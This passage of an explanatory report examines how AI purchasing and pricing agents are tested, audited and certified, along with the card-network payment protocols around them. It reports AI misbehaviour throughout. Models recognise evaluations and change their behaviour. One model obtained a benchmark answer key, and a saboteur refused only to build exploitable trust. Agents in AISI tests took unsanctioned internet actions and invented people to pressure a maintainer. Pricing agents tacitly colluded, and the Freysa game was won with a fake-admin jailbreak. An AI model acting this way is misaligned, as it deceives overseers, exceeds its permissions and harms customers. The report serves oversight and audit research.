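If a model fails 5% of the time in real use, but recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, the auditor finds a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure. To correct for this, the auditor would need to know how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

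Most measurements address only how often models recognise tests, usually by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which such remarks became more common during reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a large increase after training aimed purely at capability. This shows that the model was aware of being tested, or at least wrote about it more, but not that it behaved differently as a result. The count can also be too low, because the paper finds a gap between what a model's internal activity indicates and what the model writes.

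The evidence on behaviour is mixed. According to the same paper, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their benchmark behaviour. In another experiment, models trained on documents that describe how evaluations work scored as safer on safety tests. They never mentioned being tested, so an auditor would have found no such remarks in their reasoning.

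A search benchmark called BrowseComp provides clearer evidence of a model changing its behaviour because it recognised a test. In two of 1,266 problems, after failing to find the answer by legitimate means, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key. It tried to do so in 16 others, so it made the attempt in only about 1.4% of problems.

One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment also reasoned about whether an unauthorised request was a test. It refused, noting that this would build trust it could exploit later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. This model had written down its hidden goal, but its developers had not trained it to conceal anything.

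### Agents with live internet access

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes what agents did when a test gave them access to real people. During a July 2026 comparison of two simulated computer networks, seven models tried to solve a security challenge in 122 runs in total. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

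The results varied widely between models. The table follows from AISI's figures, which attribute both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8%** | **19** |

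A rate of 8% would be far too high for a purchasing agent. At 200 purchases a month, about 16 would involve an unsanctioned action. But AISI's conditions were much harsher than ordinary purchasing. An error in some of the instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope, and nobody had told them not to contact outsiders. But some agents exceeded the scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. A certificate would be misleading if it quoted the 8% without these conditions or applied it to all seven models.

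A short audit could easily miss the problem. An agent that misbehaves in 8% of runs has about an 18% chance of completing 20 runs without incident, and the chance is 56% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. The clean records of the other five models are also limited evidence. If AISI divided the 44 runs equally, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

The runs were not independent, although even these calculations assume they were. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one connected line of activity. This makes the true rate harder to estimate and means that an agent's behaviour in a test can depend on which agents ran before it.

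AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. It concludes that containment shouldn't depend on the model to stay within its limits. A manufacturer could apply the same principle by letting its agent contact only approved suppliers, whatever the agent's test results.

### Agents that set prices

Simulated markets, such as Andon Labs' vending simulation and Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), let researchers observe agents over thousands of deals without risking money. *Magentic Marketplace* is an open environment with agents on both sides of the market. Customers' agents search for businesses, make enquiries, sometimes negotiate, and pay. The researchers fill the market with invented customers and businesses to measure how much value the agents create and how easily others can manipulate them. The rule "seek the best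 value" is easier to test there than in real life, because the simulation contains every alternative the agent passed over.

Experiments on pricing suggest that agents can harm customers even when none of them breaks its own instructions. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses a standard economic model in which two firms repeatedly choose prices for similar products. Each unit costs $1 to make. With the paper's settings, the number of units that firm 1 sells is

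*q*₁ = 100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. If each firm sets the best price for itself given the other's price, both charge $1.473 and earn $22.30 a round. If they act as one monopoly, both charge $1.925 and earn $33.75.

The higher price is hard to sustain in a single round. If firm 1 cuts its price from $1.925 to $1.60 while firm 2 keeps its price unchanged, firm 1's profit rises to about $40.70 and firm 2's falls to about $17.10. But if firm 2 responds by competing from then on, both soon earn $22.30, and firm 1 has given up about $11.50 in every later round for a one-time gain of about $7. Two agents that remember past prices can therefore keep prices high without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion.

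The paper measures collusion by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means monopoly. The researchers ran two copies of a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 against each other for 300 rounds and repeated this 20 times.

| Condition | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.473 | 0 |
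| Monopoly benchmark | $1.925 | 1 |
| Told to maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.44 |
| Also told that its behaviour will be monitored | $1.619 | 0.28 |
| Told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.19 |
| Internal activity adjusted towards competition | $1.494 | 0.01 |

Agents told only to maximise profit charged 13% more than the competitive price. The instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price almost to the monopoly level. It also lowered the agents' profit gain, but only because they had become worse at making money, so a certifier who measured only excess profit would have approved the instruction. The warning about monitoring is a rough test of whether agents behave better when they expect to be watched. The reduction under this warning was too small to distinguish from chance, since the two 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily.

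Reading the agents' reasoning didn't help either. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive, and the profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78. Another language model read the written reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion, but its estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. Seven judge models also failed to track the change.

These results come from a small model, and stronger models may follow instructions better. The paper reports that its prompts against collusion worked better on GPT-5.4. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also found agents sensitive to a simple instruction of this kind. Without it, however, the more recent closed model in that study raised prices more than DeepSeek-R1 did, by 57% compared with 22% among identical agents that valued future profits. Short-sighted agents pushed prices down.

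High prices are common with other models too. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), models set prices in two-firm markets. Under the first of two prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in 98.9% of 900 rounds and GPT-5 did so in all 1,500. These rounds came from only three runs for Claude and five for GPT-5, and prices within a run depend on one another. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study that looked for the mechanism behind high prices. The agents in that study avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation, and they often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war.

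Sceptics object that these games leave out much of what makes collusion difficult in practice, such as uncertain demand, differing costs and new competitors. *Collusion Risks* argues that real markets also have features that make it easier, including stable rivals and predictable seasons. Both points are plausible, and the simulations can't show which matters more, but they do show that capable models can reach high prices without being told to collude.

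### Why certificates for single agents may not cover a market

The agents in these experiments mostly did what their principals asked. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) puts four different language models in charge of four competing firms and gives each agent the market facts and the goal of maximising its firm's long-run profit. An auditor would find nothing wrong with that goal, and an agent that tacitly colludes may be pursuing it well. A certificate of conformity could therefore be accurate even when the agent's collusion harms customers.

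The manufacturer could be one of those customers. If its suppliers' agents all charged 13% above the competitive price, it would overpay by about $1,170 on each $10,000 it spent, even if its own agent were honest, loyal and within budget. Comparing each price with the lowest of three quotations wouldn't reveal the overcharge, because all three would be too high.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the other agents it meets. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that adjusting only some of the agents towards competition had less effect than adjusting all of them. Using different models does not guarantee competition either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that a larger model could set a high price and a smaller competitor could follow it. Testing an agent only against copies of itself, or only against competitive opponents,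 could therefore wrongly predict how it would behave in a mixed market.

*Collusion Risks* proposes certification that takes some of this into account. The certifier would use private test markets and change them often, judge agents by their prices and profits instead of their stated reasons, and include opponents known to collude or compete. Agents would have to price sensibly near the competitive level, so an agent that avoided excess profit only by pricing badly would fail. The certificate would apply to one fixed set of instructions and lapse if anyone added to them or retrained the model. *Collusion Risks* acknowledges that an agent might compete during the test and collude afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road. It suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test, which requires access to the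 parameters.

The number of combinations would still be a problem. Twenty certified pricing agents can form 190 pairs and 4,845 groups of four. If the developer of one agent updates its model, 19 of the pairs and 969 of the groups will contain a version that nobody has tested alongside the others.

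## What payment systems check today

Card networks have begun to let agents pay before anyone has solved these auditing problems. The networks mostly check who operates an agent and what its principal has approved.

### A purchase by card

The manufacturer's agent is about to buy $400 of bearings from an approved supplier. Visa Intelligent Commerce lets agents pay by card. Its developer guide is for consumer purchases, so in this example the finance director takes the consumer's role and uses a company card. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that Google announced in 2025, has more detailed rules for mandates and disputes. AP2 also works with cards, but a real purchase might combine the two systems differently.

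The company that operates the agent must first register with Visa, giving its legal name, website, city, country, a contact address and an identifier such as a VAT number. The operator also enters the agent in Visa's registry so that Visa can validate the agent's signatures. The operator then moves from a sandbox to a certification stage and finally to production, and needs Visa's approval for each move. The certification stage uses only test data and confirms that the operator's connection to Visa meets the technical requirements. Visa also requires "related certification programs", which Visa's guide does not define. The guide describes no test of how an agent negotiates or what it chooses to buy.

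An intermediary can hold the registration for many agents. If the manufacturer bought its agent from a small software firm, that firm might have no identifier of its own for requesting card credentials, and Visa would deal with the firm through the intermediary.

The finance director then adds her card. Visa replaces the card number with a token, so the operator never has to store the number. The bank that issued the card may ask her to confirm with a one-time code or in its app. She also sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key tied to her phone or computer. The agent can't create a purchase instruction without the passkey unless Visa has approved an exception.

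Under AP2, a user who won't be present when the agent makes a purchase first signs two "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. These mandates set limits instead of specifying a finished order. Before the user signs, the agent must restate its interpretation of the request. The signing screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.

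When the agent next contacts the supplier's website under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, it signs each request, and the supplier's software rebuilds the signed text and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* adds that merchants check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that the request is then "authentic, unaltered, and comes from a trustworthy source". Cryptography can establish that the request is authentic and unaltered, but the source's trustworthiness depends on how carefully Visa chose which agents to approve.

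The supplier signs the finished order, and the agent signs "closed" versions of both mandates that contain a hash of it. If somebody later changes 40 bearings to 400, the hash no longer matches. Three parties check the mandates before any money moves:

- The credential provider, the service that holds the card token, checks the payment against the finance director's limits and releases a token for this purchase only.
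- The supplier checks the order against its own signed copy and against her limits on the goods.
- The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.

AP2 requires all of these checks to run in ordinary code, even if the supplier also uses an AI agent to sell. The specification classes an agent as "a potential attacker", which is sensible because a hidden line in an email can easily redirect one. AP2's rule to prevent an agent from spending the same open mandate twice fits this assumption poorly, because it relies on the agent to wait for a rejection of one open mandate before presenting another. A hijacked agent might not wait, so the manufacturer would also want its credential provider to count how often the agent uses each mandate.

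The payment then goes to the bank that issued the card. The message may include a signal that an agent made the purchase, and the bank can approve it, decline it or ask the finance director to confirm. Fraud filters can flag legitimate purchases by agents. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, quotes Lev Brodsky of the payments firm FinteqHub, who points out that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks suspicious but is routine for an agent. Filters can also miss a pointless purchase if it is for a normal amount and from a regular supplier.

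If the bearings turn out to be the wrong size, the manufacturer may dispute the charge. The parties can then collect the signed mandates and receipts, recompute the hashes and confirm that they match. AP2 treats the result as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, but leaves open how a network should use it to settle a dispute. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification for similar mandates, also puts dispute resolution out of scope. The records could even hurt the manufacturer's case, because the supplier can use them to prove that the agent had permission to spend $400 there.

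### What fits into a mandate

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, and it shows in more detail what a principal can put into a mandate. It uses a chain of up to three signed credentials:

1. The card's provider signs a credential for the cardholder, which lasts about a year.
2. The cardholder signs the limits for the agent, which last between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final order and payment, and these signatures last about five minutes.

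The cardholder's signature covers the agent's key, and the provider's signature covers the cardholder's key, so anyone who trusts the provider can check the whole chain. The short lifetimes reduce the damage from a stolen key or an outdated limit. The finance director would have to sign new limits at least 13 times a year to keep the agent working without a break.

Mastercard distinguishes between limits that software can enforce, such as the amount, the payee and the merchant, and descriptions that only provide context, such as a product's name, brand, colour or size. A draft posted at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, also lists budgets and recurring payments among the enforceable limits. The manufacturer's supplier list, $2,000 sign-off rule and monthly budget can therefore all be set as enforceable limits. "Size 20 mm" would be a description, so a wrong-sized bearing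 could pass every automatic check. There is no field for enforcing "never deceive a supplier" or "seek the best value".

The IETF draft, an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, identifies another gap. These limits authorise an action but don't tie it to conditions at the time the agent acts. Suppose the finance director approves an order of bearings on Monday, and a forgotten delivery of the same bearings arrives on Tuesday. The mandate is still valid on Wednesday, although the firm no longer needs the order.

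In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), asks how we can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". His answer is a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. Such a record can show that an agent exceeded an enforceable limit, but it is much less useful for finding out whether an agent that stayed within its limits did the job well.

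### Five schemes and five claims

Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, has published the Agentic Mobile Protocol for digital wallets, which differs more from the card networks' approach. According to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*, the protocol establishes an agent's identity and certifies its "authorised capabilities". A separate Agent Trust Rating determines whether the agent is trustworthy and how much autonomy it gets. This resembles Baxi's tiers, in which audit scores determine what an agent may do. But Ant's rating is proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether a high rating predicts good conduct.

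ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. It defines registries for agents' identities, for feedback from past customers and for results reported by outside validators. Gong describes it as a set of agent registries, which is more accurate than the description in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *SoK* describes it as an interface through which agents control tokens, with spending limits and revocation, but mentions elsewhere that a related proposal relies on ERC-8004 for portable reputations.

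The table compares what each scheme offers as evidence for the five claims.

| Scheme | Accountability | Authority | Software | Behaviour | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Signature from an approved agent | Signed evidence of the user's permission | None | None | None |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Chain of keys from card provider to user to agent | Signed limits, some enforceable | None | None | None |
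| Google AP2 | Signature from the user or a trusted agent provider | Signed limits on goods and payment | None | None | None |
| Ant Agentic Mobile Protocol | Digital identity for the agent | Certified capabilities | None described | Trust rating, method proprietary | None |
| ERC-8004 | Registered identity, not necessarily tied to a legal person | None | Optional reports from validators | Customer feedback; optional reports from validators | None |

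As far as their published descriptions show, none of the five systems requires anyone to test an agent's behaviour before it may pay, and none offers evidence about the agent's objective. Ant's rating and the ERC-8004 feedback are partial exceptions. Feedback is evidence of past conduct, but customers can only report what they noticed. A supplier who fell for an invented quote might leave the purchasing agent a good review. An operator could also create fake customers to praise its own agent.

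The designers had good reasons to check only authority. A signature is either valid or not, a supplier can check it in milliseconds, and everybody gets the same answer. No comparable test exists for honesty. Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, reports that the Verifiable Intent specification has an optional slot for a separate attestation about the agent and that a companion document names behavioural trust as a gap. Pico's company sells a product meant to fill that gap, so it has an interest in emphasising it, but the contents of Mastercard's three credentials support the claim that the gap exists.

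### The Know Your Agent plan

On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they would work on a shared Know Your Agent framework. They want a platform that has registered an agent with one network to avoid repeating most of the work for another. The companies' release, Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), lists three parts:

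- Each agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation.
- Each agent undergoes an assessment against "security and behavioral requirements".
- The networks continuously monitor each agent's identity and transactions, and use the results in further assessments and certification.

The assessment would go further than any of the five schemes if it included real tests of behaviour. The release doesn't name a test, pass mark or examiner, or say whether a certificate would lapse when the operator changes the model. The three companies "will now explore" common principles, so the assessment is still a plan. Reuters reports that each network would keep its own approval and risk processes, so one of them might still not approve an agent with a shared certificate.

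The monitoring could be more useful than the initial assessment, because a network handles far more purchases than any single firm. Suppose a model update doubles the share of payments that customers dispute, from 0.5% to 1%. The manufacturer would see two disputes a month instead of one and have no reason for concern. A network that handles 10,000 such agents would see 20,000 instead of 10,000, and could warn everyone who uses the model.

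This works only for harms that somebody notices and disputes. If the agent overpays by 10% on every order, nobody files a dispute. Privacy rules make such losses harder for a network to find. Under Verifiable Intent, the network receives the final payment details, and the merchant receives the contents of the order. The network could see that the manufacturer paid $400 but not whether it got 40 bearings or 30.

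### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

Visa, Mastercard and Ant International plan to work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that the work covers payment ecosystems in Singapore. The work builds on the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework, which MAS published with banks and technology firms on 3 July 2026.

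SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* compares this to the rule that a second person must approve a transaction, except that software gives the approval. If the purchasing agent proposes a $2,400 order, the checkpoint compares the order with the agent's mandate and current limits, finds that it needs sign-off, and sends it to a person. The checkpoint also records the proposal, the check and the outcome so a reviewer can later reconstruct what happened.

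The argument for this design is that even a carefully tested model can take a forbidden action once it is in use. SAFR therefore resembles the monitors Schneider analysed and has the same limits.

Charltons Quantum reports that firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury, wealth management, and drafting material for clients. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate any in future. Charltons Quantum still expects inspectors to ask about it eventually, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape how MAS supervises firms. This is only a law firm's forecast, though it seems plausible.

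### Two pilots

In November 2026, Daly reported two tests of Know Your Agent checks. The first is a live pilot by Visa and the payment software companies BILL and Billtrust, in which agents initiate and complete payments of invoices that the buyer has already approved. Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise the agent, which can then have BILL complete the payment.

The second involves Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, and Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company. Hyundai Card's agent managed euros in an account in Frankfurt and could request currency exchanges when the account needed them. Kinexys checked the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's own AI agent could then carry out the trade, pass it to a person or refuse it. The companies have finished the first phase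 of this proof of concept, in which one agent dealt with one other. In later phases, one agent will deal with many.

Both pilots avoid the hardest parts of the purchasing agent's job. In the Visa pilot, the buyer approves the invoice before the agent pays it, so the agent has little opportunity to overpay or mislead a supplier. In the Kinexys test, the agent dealt with a bank under a mandate agreed in advance. Daly concludes that the industry is still far from agents that choose vendors, negotiate terms and complete the deal on their own. Brodsky expects agent payments to remain limited to those a human has approved in advance until payment and fraud systems include Know Your Agent checks, which would reduce false alarms.

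Much of the rest is at an early stage, so the table separates what exists from what companies and standards groups have only announced or proposed.

| Project | What exists | What is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Specification, sample code and the live invoice pilot | Wider use beyond Visa's network |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Draft 0.1 and open-source code | Integration into Mastercard Agent Pay, promised in March 2026 |
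| Google AP2 | Version 0.2 and sample code | Formal standard from the FIDO Alliance, an authentication industry group |
| Ant Agentic Mobile Protocol | Published protocol; work with wallet partners | Adoption by those wallets |
| ERC-8004 | Draft with limited use by early 2026 | Final approval as a standard |
| SAFR | Published framework and trials in three areas | Revised versions and sandbox tests |
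| Shared Know Your Agent framework | An agreement to collaborate | Common principles, certification and monitoring |
| Kinexys and Hyundai Card | First phase of a proof of concept | Tests with more than two agents |

### Checking the person behind the agent

All of this relies heavily on identifying the person or firm responsible for the agent. There is a strong practical case for this, because a developer may replace an agent's model every few months but remain the same company with the same bank account. Banks already know how to verify companies and check them for money laundering. Gong notes that in conventional finance a software agent can't just appear as a counterparty, because somebody has to open an account, pass these checks and accept liability.

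Identification also gives principals a reason to be careful. If the manufacturer has to pay for whatever its agent orders, it will probably test the agent before raising its spending limits, so the networks don't need to understand how every agent works.

This protects the supplier better than it protects the manufacturer. A supplier cheated by the agent knows whom to pursue, but if the agent wastes the manufacturer's money, the credential just identifies the manufacturer, which is the victim. In one month, the agent could spend the whole $10,000 budget on unneeded bearings, in five payments of $2,000 to an approved supplier. The operator's registration, the finance director's mandate and the agent's signatures would all be valid.

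The manufacturer might have a claim against the company that built the agent, but it would need evidence that the agent performed badly, and the mandate shows only that the agent had permission. Even the supplier is not fully protected, because it may never find out that it was deceived, and a fraudulent firm can pass an identity check and run out of money before anybody sues it.

### Losses with valid credentials

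Two losses from the cryptocurrency world show how an agent with working credentials can send money to the wrong person.

Freysa was a public game in which an AI agent controlled a wallet. Its developers told the agent never to release the money, and players paid a fee for each message in which they tried to persuade it to do so. In November 2024, after 481 attempts had failed, a player sent a message made to look like the start of a new administrator session. The player claimed that the function for approving transfers was meant for *incoming* money, and then offered to donate $100. The agent called the function and sent the player the whole prize of about 13.2 ether, then worth about $47,000.

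The organisers had invited people to try this, so it wasn't a theft. The agent had authority over the wallet, and nobody had altered its software or stolen a key. Only the claim about its behaviour proved false. By the rule of three, 481 failed attempts would suggest a success rate of at most about 0.6% per attempt, but that figure is a poor guide to how a player with a better idea would do. The ban on transfers existed only in the agent's instructions. A monitor in front of the wallet could have enforced it, but then no player could have won the game.

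AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrencies on the social network X, had its own wallet. In March 2025, it sent 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, to an attacker. Its maintainer, who posts as rxbt, said the attacker had gained access to the dashboard for managing the agent and queued two replies that prompted the transfer. The maintainer also said the agent's core systems were unaffected.

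Here the claim about authority failed. The wallet accepted the transfers as genuine, but the person who gave the instructions had no right to give them. Testing the model for honesty or hidden aims would have helped little, because the agent roughly followed the instructions entered in its control panel. An AP2-style mandate might have prevented the loss, since the attacker would also have needed a signature from the owner's device. But if the owner had already signed an open mandate with a high limit and no list of recipients, the attacker could have used that.

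The maintainer couldn't ask a bank to reverse the transfers, as a cardholder sometimes can. Many payments between agents also have less protection than a card purchase. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that agents on one platform, Virtuals, have made more than $3 million in transactions with each other without escrow or verification. Nobody has audited the estimate, and it measures money at risk, not money lost.

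## AI auditing in practice and in law

None of the payment schemes requires a test of how an agent behaves, so a manufacturer that wants its agent's behaviour certified has to go outside them. The closest available option is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that also sells insurance for agents. Accredited bodies can certify a company against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that this standard covers the company's management system, not the agent's behaviour. Other organisations evaluate the models that agents run on, usually under private contracts with the developers.

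What any of these can establish depends on how much the examiner gets to see and how much it has to take on trust.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

At level 1, auditors test one system through an API. They can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off some of its safety filters. The company also gives them an organisation chart, some internal documents and interviews with key staff. This is enough to find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not one that takes skill to draw out, or a second model the company never mentioned.

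Level 2 adds partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of past incidents and interviews across several departments. Auditors rerun some of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. They also check that customers receive the model that was audited, and that the company followed its release gate, the checks a model must pass before release.

Auditors at level 3 have full access to every model and may examine any decision. They monitor the company's computing continuously, so they would probably notice a large undisclosed training run. At level 4, auditors assume the company is actively trying to cheat. They use hardware attestation, logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams that work independently. Only this level can rule out material deception by the company.

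| Level | Duration | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
| 2: moderate | Months | That their samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
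| 4: very high | Continuous | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 1 to be the highest level reached in current practice and levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They recommend level 1 for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call the cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that large investments begin soon.

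The manufacturer's agent spends at most $120,000 a year, so the cheapest of these audits would cost at least two and a half times the agent's annual spending. If the model's developer paid for the audit and spread the cost evenly over 10,000 customers, each would pay $30 to $60. That is affordable, but the audit would cover the developer's model and practices, and the auditors would not see the manufacturer's instructions or supplier list.

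The levels also measure protection against deception by the company, which is a different problem from deception by the model. A developer could answer every question truthfully without knowing what its model aims at. Level 2 auditors are supposed to use the model's internals to investigate sandbagging, but in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, auditors who could also train the models classified only two of five correctly. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at level 3. Level 4 adds stronger checks on the company, but these wouldn't reveal a hidden objective that no existing method can find.

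### Why auditors should examine the company

An audit can be right about the model it examined and still give a misleading picture of the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- **The auditor examines the wrong model.** Developers run many models at once, including cheaper versions, internal tools and versions for particular customers. A good result for the flagship says little about the cheaper model that a purchasing agent might use.
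- **The configuration changes.** The same model can behave differently after somebody edits its instructions, loosens a filter or connects a new tool.
- **Safe parts form an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the harm when other software has it carry out a long series of steps. The opposite also happens, since strong controls around a worrying model can keep the risk low.
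- **Security is strong in one place and weak in another.** A company may protect its public product well but store the model's parameters carelessly. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to look at a company's models, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware records can reveal a model that the company didn't mention. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain, helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

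This is a convincing argument for auditing developers, but the same reasoning applies to the firms that use their models. In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC argued that a certificate for a model's provider doesn't show that a bank has configured a particular agent properly. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but its argument holds regardless. The manufacturer's $2,000 sign-off rule exists only in the manufacturer's own software, so no audit of the model's developer would cover it.

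### When a finding should expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate should be flagged or downgraded pending review. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

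Baxi's certificates, by contrast, lose value at a fixed rate. Tying expiry to conditions works better when somebody notices that the model has changed, but if nobody does, the certificate keeps its full value, whereas Baxi's would have lost some. A sensible scheme would probably combine the two approaches, and Brundage and colleagues allow for time limits.

Deciding which changes matter is harder. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this yet. AIUC's long list of candidates includes changes to the model, instructions, tools, memory, spending authority and approval thresholds. AIUC counts only changes that could reasonably alter the risk or undermine a control or an earlier conclusion, so the certificate doesn't lapse every time an email enters the agent's memory. It also prefers to retest only what a change affects. If the manufacturer raised its sign-off limit from $2,000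 to $5,000, an auditor would need to retest the payment controls but probably not the agent's honesty in negotiations.

### Most published methods are still proposals

Few published audits have tried to examine a whole AI system. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed work on what they call system integration audits, which examine how a model interacts with other components, people and other AI systems.

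The reviewers searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After software removed retracted papers and duplicates, about 2,800 remained. The reviewers read the titles and abstracts, discussed any disagreements, and kept 58 documents that treated integration as a central part of an audit.

About two-thirds of these documents (38, or 65.5%) only propose or outline an audit method. More than half don't specify an auditor's role, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Nearly three-quarters rely on internal auditing, often because outsiders can't get the data or the model. Davis and colleagues observe that in these cases the auditor is in effect auditing itself.

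Even audits that claim to cover a system sometimes measure only the model. The review cites a study of skin cancer software that set out to audit "systems" but reported only how accurately the models classified images. The equivalent for the manufacturer would be an audit that tested how well the model picks the cheapest quotation but not whether the payment software charges the right supplier.

Audits that span two companies were the rarest. A model's developer and the firm building on it seldom worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. The firm may not even know that a change is coming. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts and left it with only an online form for appeals. A purchasing agent that lost access to its model this way might have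 dozens of orders open, and a certificate based on tests of the agent's honesty would not cover what happens to them.

The review's search predates AIUC-1 and the payment protocols, and academic databases tend to miss work by companies. Only three of the 58 documents concern finance. The results are therefore better evidence about research in 2024 than about what auditors do now.

### AIUC-1

AIUC launched its certificate in 2025. The process begins with scoping, evidence collection and technical tests, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which makes a customer service agent. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that in the final audit, an outside auditor assesses the evidence against the standard. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must review the code, settings and logs of the working product. The British standards body BSI also performs these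 audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC tests the agent itself, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate.

AIUC repeats its tests every quarter between annual audits, according to Zeltser. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that the tests cover more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, which AIUC updates every quarter.

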